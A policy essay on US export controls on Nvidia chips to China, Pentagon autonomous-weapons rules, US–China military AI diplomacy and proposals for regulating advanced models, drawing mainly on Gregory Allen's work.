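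Huang has repeatedly said that the Chinese military is not interested in Nvidia's products, but procurement records suggest otherwise. The Wire China found that at least 23 Chinese companies that Nvidia names as partners had won bids since 2022 to supply military-linked organisations on the Entity List. Some tenders specified Nvidia chips, but the records did not show Nvidia products in every deal.

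American chips can also help the Chinese military indirectly. CSET's *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute* describes a March 2025 notice in which a military unit in Anhui Province sought a cyber training system that would work with DeepSeek and other large models. A ban on chip sales to the military would not prevent this, because a civilian company had already used the chips to train the model.

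In November 2026 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, reported that China's military was trying to get around the controls because Chinese processors still lagged behind American ones (AsiaOne, *China seeks advanced Nvidia chips for AI weapons despite US curbs*, 2026). Stan's *US report* (2026) credits the controls with keeping the Chinese military behind. Huawei had evidently not yet matched Nvidia after four years of restrictions, though Huang's warning is about the longer run.

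The H200, a much more powerful chip than the H20, provided a rough test of the argument for selling chips to China. In January 2026 BIS adopted a policy that made licensed sales to China possible. Wu and Gorin, in *How Buying Nvidia H200 Chips Could Boost China's AI Power*, cite an estimate that such sales would let China buy twice as much AI computing power as it could produce at home. Janet Egan of CNAS told them that keeping advanced chips out of military use was "virtually impossible". But Beijing decided to block H200 imports. Allen discussed both that decision and the new American policy in *The Future of Nvidia's H200 in China*.

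Nvidia did ship some H200 chips to customers based in China, but EconoTimes reports that they made up less than 1 percent of its data centre revenue in the quarter that ended in July 2026. Chinese restrictions kept Nvidia from selling everything its licences allowed, and the company took a $400 million charge related to the H200 in the first half of its financial year.

Beijing had the chance to buy a great deal of computing power and turned most of it down, which weakens the claim that sales will keep China dependent. *In the shadow of U.S. export controls* (Ruwitch, 2025) had already found that China's chip industry was rushing to escape the restrictions even as President Trump seemed ready to loosen them. Huang could reply that the earlier bans had taught Beijing not to rely on Nvidia, and nobody can know what Beijing would have done without them.

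Chinese companies still wanted the chips. According to Perry World House, ByteDance and Alibaba train their language models on advanced American chips in third countries.

### Can Washington enforce the rules?

Remote access means renting the use of AI chips in a data centre abroad. No chip enters China, so the practice was generally legal until November 2026. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, describes giant data centres in Malaysia that became a key source of Nvidia computing for China's leading AI companies, and argues that the US government mostly chose this system, for good reasons. Remote access also weakens the complaint about lost revenue, because Nvidia still sells the chips, but to the data centre's owner instead of the Chinese company that uses them.

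In its last days, the Biden administration tried to gain control over such data centres through its AI Diffusion Framework of January 2025, which extended licence requirements for advanced AI chips to most of the world. The framework largely exempted close allies and capped how many chips most other countries could buy. It would have given the US government a say over large data centres almost everywhere, while annoying many friendly governments. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it was rescinding the framework.

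The problem came back in 2026. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *US reviews China's remote access to Nvidia chips* that by August BIS was mapping how Chinese companies legally rent Nvidia chips, after the Chinese model Kimi K3 drew attention to the practice. Tom's Hardware's *New US export controls reportedly target Chinese access to remote AI servers* called the rule then being prepared a cut-down version of the Diffusion Framework.

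BIS released the rule on November 16. Haslam (2026), in *New US rules aim to close loophole, restrict Chinese firms’ remote access*, says the rule is meant to stop companies from using cloud services to bypass the limits on physical chips. *Recursive Self-Denial*, a December 2026 analysis by the economic research firm Rhodium Group, adds that the rule requires licences for five countries with a high risk of diversion, mostly in Southeast Asia. The rule also makes it harder for Chinese chip designers to use foreign factories. Enforcing it will require finding out who is really using a data centre, as well as counting chips, and front companies can sign rental contracts more easily than they can smuggle servers.

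Smuggling is hard to measure. CNAS estimated in 2025 that smugglers had brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a median estimate of 140,000. Such a wide range is a sign of how little the authorities can see. Allen had sought an extra $44.6 million a year for BIS, which is about the price of a thousand advanced AI chips at the $25,000 to $60,000 each that he cited in 2025.

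The Megaspeed case suggests that money is only part of the problem. Megaspeed, a Singapore company, rents Nvidia-powered computing to Chinese customers. Croucher (2026) reports in *Nvidia's China saga shows why America should sprint on AI* that investigators have looked into whether the company's chips reached China, which Megaspeed denies. Rhodium Group recounts reports that the Commerce Department paused its investigation after Nvidia's general counsel contacted BIS, and that the department delayed putting Megaspeed on the Entity List for months despite pressure from Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and others. Commerce listed Megaspeed and six other Southeast Asian organisations on November 23. A listing does not prove smuggling, and EconoTimes wrote in early December that investigators had not established that any chips were diverted.

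Huang was once certain that nobody was diverting Nvidia's chips to China, according to CBS News' *Huang's testimony contrasts with past remarks on China and chips*. On December 3 he told the Senate committee that he had not believed Megaspeed was diverting chips, but had come to recognise that "no company alone can stop smuggling". Nvidia has developed software called Fleet Intelligence to help detect smuggling, and plans to cover more than 100,000 chips already in data centres.

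*Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee* (Hendrix, 2026) records the committee's Republican chairman, Tim Scott, listing smuggling, intermediaries in third countries and remote access as ways around the controls. Elizabeth Warren, its senior Democrat, asked why the government had let Huang put national security at risk.

### The compute gap to 2030

Rhodium Group has estimated how much stricter enforcement could achieve. It compares the compute installed in the United States with all the compute available to Chinese firms. In its first scenario, Trump bargains with Beijing and lets Chinese firms rent American compute through the largest US cloud companies. In the second, Washington cracks down on smuggling and remote access and withdraws the H200 licences, which raises the American advantage in 2027 from 6 to 12 times China's compute. The results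 for 2030 also depend on how well China expands its own chip production.

| US compute as a multiple of China's | 2027 | 2030, weak Chinese production | 2030, strong Chinese production |
|---|---|---|---|
| Renting through US cloud companies | 7 | 5 | 3 |
| Strict enforcement | 12 | 17 | 5 |

Enforcement makes a large difference in 2027. By 2030 Chinese production matters at least as much, since it can reduce the American advantage under strict enforcement from 17 to 5. This supports Allen's view that the controls on chipmaking equipment are the most important.

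If Huang is right that strict enforcement would spur China into strong chip production, while a more open policy would keep its production weak, the estimates give the United States a fivefold advantage in compute in 2030 under either policy. Selling access would therefore gain the United States nothing in relative compute by that date, though strict enforcement would leave China with a much stronger chip industry going into the 2030s. If China's production does not depend on American policy, as Allen's argument implies, strict enforcement gives the United States the larger advantage whether that production is strong or weak. These are projections, and nobody yet knows how many good chips Chinese factories will be able to make.

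People also disagree about whether a lead in 2027 is worth more than one in 2030. Anthropic and many other supporters of tight controls think AI systems may soon be able to build their own successors without human help, which could give the first country to get there a decisive lead. On that view, a big advantage now is worth the risk of a stronger Chinese chip industry later. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in July 2026 that America "should not sell powerful chips or chipmaking equipment to China". Huang plays down self-improving AI as one more step in normal development, and on his view the long contest for customers matters more. Rhodium Group expects Washington to continue between the two scenarios without a clear strategy, because it fears Chinese retaliation and because Trump's technology advisers keep gaining and losing influence.

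## Military AI, safety rules and talks with China

A lead in compute helps the US military only if the armed forces use AI. Allen worked on military adoption of AI at the JAIC, and he has since argued that the Pentagon should adopt it much faster, under rules suited to the ways the technology fails.

### Faster adoption

In *U.S. Senate AI Insight Forum*, Allen told senators that the Pentagon's own policies and processes held back military AI more than the technology did. Each weapons programme usually buys and maintains its own computers, so command centres fill up with one-of-a-kind systems that can't easily share data. Allen wanted Congress to pay for shared infrastructure. He also wanted more AI projects to become programs of record, the Pentagon's term for acquisitions with their own lasting place in the budget, because projects without that status often fail after development. Budget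 and staffing rules discouraged commands in the field from giving developers feedback and data. The few AI experts in government had poor prospects of promotion and spent much of their time fighting bureaucracy.

The shortage of field data affects safety as well as speed. A machine learning model may perform badly when conditions differ from the examples it was trained on. Allen wrote in 2022 that the US military had decades of experience in preventing accidents with ordinary software, but much less with machine learning. The Pentagon had adopted five ethical principles for AI in February 2020, while he was at the JAIC. Among other things, they require the military to detect unintended behaviour and to be able to switch off a system that shows it.

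Allen told another Senate panel in 2023 that there was "no inherent trade-off" between reducing AI's risks and gaining its benefits. Better data and testing can serve both aims, but reviews take time. In his work on autonomous weapons, Allen warns that too many reviews could stop a useful system altogether.

The Pentagon has since made autonomy a higher priority. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth proposed an Autonomous Warfare Command in the autumn of 2026. Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, reported that officials had set deadlines for the work two months later.

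### What Directive 3000.09 requires

In CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*, Allen disputes the belief, held by many people including senior officers, that American policy requires a person to approve every lethal attack. General Mike Murray, then head of Army Futures Command, said something close to this in 2021. An army colonel working on defences against drones said that existing policy required a human "within the decision cycle", and Allen wrote that he was "simply wrong".

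The Pentagon issued its policy on autonomous weapons, Defense Department Directive 3000.09, in November 2012. The directive neither bans these weapons nor requires a "human in the loop", a phrase that Allen said appears nowhere in Pentagon policy. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) likewise says that US policy does not prohibit lethal autonomous weapons. Opponents of these weapons also misread the directive. Lawfare points out that Human Rights Watch called it the world's first moratorium on them.

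The directive defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further human intervention. A missile that steers itself toward a tank chosen by a soldier is therefore only semi-autonomous. The Israeli Harpy, a decades-old drone, can circle for up to nine hours until it detects enemy radar and then attack the source. It counts as autonomous even though it needs only ordinary software, because the definition does not mention machine learning.

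The 2012 text required anyone proposing an autonomous weapon to get approval from the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff and two under secretaries of defense, unless the weapon was exempt. These officials had to certify that the weapon met 11 requirements, in addition to the usual demands of law, safety standards and AI ethics. Cyber weapons and some defensive systems were exempt, including the kind of counter-drone system the colonel thought the policy forbade.

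Allen thought the best proof of the review's rigour was that no Pentagon organisation had attempted it. But this is poor evidence of how well the review would work, because there are other possible reasons it went unused. His own examples suggest that officers don't propose weapons they think are forbidden. A Pentagon spokesperson also said in 2019 that no weapon had yet been required to undergo the review, which Breaking Defense (2023) suggests could mean either that no proposal had met the conditions for it or that officials had granted waivers.

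Allen saw no need for a broad rewrite, but he wanted the Pentagon to decide how the review applied to retraining. Developers must keep updating a machine learning model as battlefield conditions change, and a full review of every update could make the process "insurmountable". He proposed that reviewers approve the methods for collecting new training data and testing updates, then specify which new features would require another review.

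The Pentagon revised the directive on January 25, 2023. Garamone (2023), in *DOD Updates Autonomy in Weapons System Directive*, wrote for the department that its core was unchanged. The main additions concerned how the review works:

- A weapon needs a new review if its algorithms, mission, targets or operating environment change substantially.
- Adding autonomy to an existing weapon can also trigger a review.
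- A flow chart helps officials decide which systems need review, and a new working group advises on the process.
- Designers must limit the area in which an autonomous weapon can attack, as well as the time.

Michael Horowitz, the Pentagon official in charge of the policy, told reporters that the new text also made clear that the exemptions were from review, and were not a list of what the military could build. Allen had asked for this clarification. The text addresses retraining less fully, because someone still has to decide whether an updated model differs "substantially" from the one that passed. In Defense One's *When May a Robot Kill?* (2023), Allen said the revision showed the department wanted a high procedural and technical bar for such weapons, "but not a ban".

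### The case for a binding ban

Human Rights Watch (2023) replied that the standard is not strict enough, and that some weapons should be illegal however carefully officials review them. It and Harvard Law School's human rights clinic want a treaty that bans all autonomous weapons that target people, as well as weapons that by their nature operate without meaningful human control. The treaty would allow other autonomous weapons but require that they stay under human control. More than 70 countries supported some kind of new treaty in early 2023.

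The group has three main complaints about the directive. Senior officials can waive the review "in cases of urgent military need", which is when pressure to use an untested weapon would be greatest. The directive requires "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force, but does not say what level is appropriate or who decides. And the Pentagon won't discuss individual weapons, so outsiders can't check whether it follows its own rules. The directive also does not cover the CIA, which has actively taken part in drone strikes.

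Human Rights Watch also noticed weaker wording in the 2023 text. The old version used the word "ensure" about the robustness of weapons, while the new one uses "sufficient confidence". The new version also dropped a reference to unauthorised parties gaining control of a weapon. A Pentagon official said the word "control" had caused confusion and that the duty to preserve human judgment remained.

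According to Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, the US government told a United Nations meeting in 2016 that it had deliberately kept the standard of human judgment flexible because the right level depends on the situation. A ship's crew under attack by many missiles, for example, has less time to decide than people planning a strike. But this argument is much stronger for flexible rules on defensive systems than for weapons that target people, and the proposed treaty already treats the two differently.

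Verification is a harder problem for a ban. Just Security describes the Altius drones made by the American company Anduril, which can reportedly find and track targets by themselves, although an operator makes the final decision to attack. A government could change that rule without changing the drone's appearance, so an inspector might be unable to tell a legal weapon from an illegal one. China's narrow proposal for a ban, which Allen criticised in 2019, is another reason for doubt. These doubts about a ban don't affect the complaint about waivers and secrecy, which Washington could address without a treaty.

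In 2026 a White House memorandum ordered the Pentagon to review and update the directive within 90 days, as part of a push to speed up military AI. In response, Just Security argued for sharper definitions rather than a complete overhaul. For example, the directive does not make clear whether a drone swarm sent to attack a formation of tanks may search for the individual tanks if the formation scatters.

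### Talks with China's military

American rules do nothing about faults in Chinese systems. Allen's example was an AI early-warning system that falsely warns China's military of a surprise US attack. China might then strike first while believing it was retaliating.

In May 2022, in CSIS's *One Key Challenge for Diplomacy on AI*, Allen disclosed that while he was at the Joint Artificial Intelligence Center (JAIC), the Pentagon had twice asked China's military for talks on reducing the risks of military AI. Both times the Chinese military refused to put the subject on the agenda. The requests were unclassified, but the US government had not made them public.

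Chinese figures had been calling for dialogue. Zhou Bo, a senior colonel, had written in *The New York Times* in 2020 that the two countries would need more rules on AI, and Fu Ying, whose warnings Allen had heard in Beijing, had published similar appeals. Allen thought China was winning praise for these statements without doing anything. He wanted the two militaries to talk directly because China's armed forces belong to the Communist Party, and the foreign ministry has limited authority to speak for them. But he saw little incentive for China's military to agree, since the United States was already publishing a great deal about its own safety efforts.

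Allen's account is better evidence than conference speeches because he was in a position to know about the refusals. But it comes from one side, and he does not date the requests or say what reasons the Chinese gave. A military that is behind might avoid such talks simply to hide its weaknesses.

The United States also sought agreement among other countries. In February 2023 the State Department launched the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, a set of voluntary commitments on matters such as testing, training and legal review. More than fifty countries had endorsed it by the end of 2024, but China had not. Like the directive, the declaration regulates military AI without banning autonomous weapons. Human Rights Watch had already objected to the US preference for voluntary commitments over new international law.

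The declaration's first version also called for human control over decisions to use nuclear weapons, but the final version left this out. When Presidents Biden and Xi met in Lima in November 2024, they affirmed that people should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. CNAS's *Trump Should Talk to Xi About Military AI* (2026) describes this as the result of a year of grinding diplomacy and recommends further measures to prevent accidents. The Lima statement would not prevent the accident Allen had described, because a leader who personally orders a nuclear strike may still be relying on a false warning from an AI system.

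### Chip controls and cooperation

Allen has supported both chip controls and talks. He called diplomacy on military AI "worth pursuing" in May 2022, and that October he defended the new chip controls. A government subject to the controls might well suspect that American safety proposals are another attempt to hold it back. China linked the two subjects at the first formal US–China talks on AI, held in Geneva in May 2024, where its officials protested against US "restrictions and suppression" in the field.

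However, the order of events does not support a simple conflict between export controls and talks. The Chinese military's refusals came before the October 2022 controls, though after the measures against ZTE and possibly after those against Huawei. The Geneva talks and the Lima statement came after two rounds of broad chip controls. When Beijing suspended separate talks on nuclear arms control in July 2024, it blamed American arms sales to Taiwan.

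Chip controls did not prevent all cooperation between the United States and China, but the results were modest. Neither side gave up much by promising to keep a human in charge of nuclear weapons. Sharing test methods or accident reports would require more trust, which the controls may make harder to build.

Washington could offer to relax the controls in return for talks. That would be awkward for Allen's position, because he wants to restrict chips partly to limit the military AI the talks would cover. The controls can limit how much AI China's military builds, but they do not make that AI safer.

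Jack Shanahan, the retired general who had led the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center (JAIC), took part in an unofficial meeting with Chinese experts in Thailand in May 2024. He told DefenseScoop (2024) that autonomous weapons and nuclear command were too serious to ignore, and that he hoped the discussions would inform official ones.

### Rules for the most advanced models

Allen has also supported regulating civilian AI. In *Advanced Technology*, Allen (2023) recommended that the government license the most advanced models and make cloud companies check who their customers are. Existing rules cover many uses of AI, such as bank lending and aircraft, but one large model may give medical advice, help an engineer and discuss military strategy. Allen therefore saw a need for general rules as well as rules for each industry. The customer checks would help the government find out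 who is using AI chips remotely.

As in the 2017 report, Allen was concerned that technology was making dangerous activities cheaper. During the battle for Mosul in 2016, the Islamic State flew more than 300 drone missions in one month, about 100 of them to deliver explosives. It typically used commercial drones that cost around $650. The American biological weapons programme of the Second World War employed about 4,000 people, whereas the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo completed many of the steps in the 1990s with only a handful of experts, though its biological attacks failed. Allen also repeated his warning about forged video. A fake video of Ukraine's president surrendering had fooled few people in 2022, but he noted that early cyberattacks had also been clumsy.

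The drones and the cult's weapons only weakly support the case for licensing AI models, since neither depended on one. Allen also did not specify which models would need a licence or what tests they would have to pass. His statement to the AI Insight Forum dealt with military adoption and proposed no rules for advanced models.

In October 2024 Allen and his CSIS colleague Georgia Adamson published recommendations for the international network of AI Safety Institutes. The institutes are government bodies that study and test advanced models, generally without the power to regulate them. Ten members, including the United States, Britain and the European Union but not China, had launched the network that May.

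The second edition of the International AI Safety Report, produced with help from over 100 experts, came out in February 2026. In *Inside The Second International AI Safety Report* (2026), an episode of The AI Policy Podcast, Allen called the report the closest thing in the world to a scientific consensus on AI's present and future. Stephen Casper, one of its writers, told him that developers began reporting in 2025 that their models might help novices make biological or chemical weapons. Allen said he was potentially more interested in what a model could do for an average user than in what a thousand geniuses could get out of it. This fits his earlier concern about cheap weapons, but he was not proposing new regulation.

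Later that month he turned to a dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic, the company that makes the AI model Claude. Rosen (2026) recounts in *The Pentagon-Anthropic dispute reflects governance failures* that Anthropic refused contract language that would have let the military use its technology for "all lawful purposes". Fully autonomous weapons were among the disputed uses. On March 4 the Pentagon formally notified Anthropic that it considered the company a supply chain risk, a designation it had never before applied to an American company.

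Allen devoted two podcast episodes to Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon. The description of the first, CSIS's *Inside Anthropic's Standoff with the Pentagon*, mentions the best arguments for either side but not Allen's own verdict. He reads Directive 3000.09 as not banning autonomous weapons, which helps explain why the contract's wording mattered. A contract for "all lawful purposes" could allow the Pentagon to use Claude in such a weapon.
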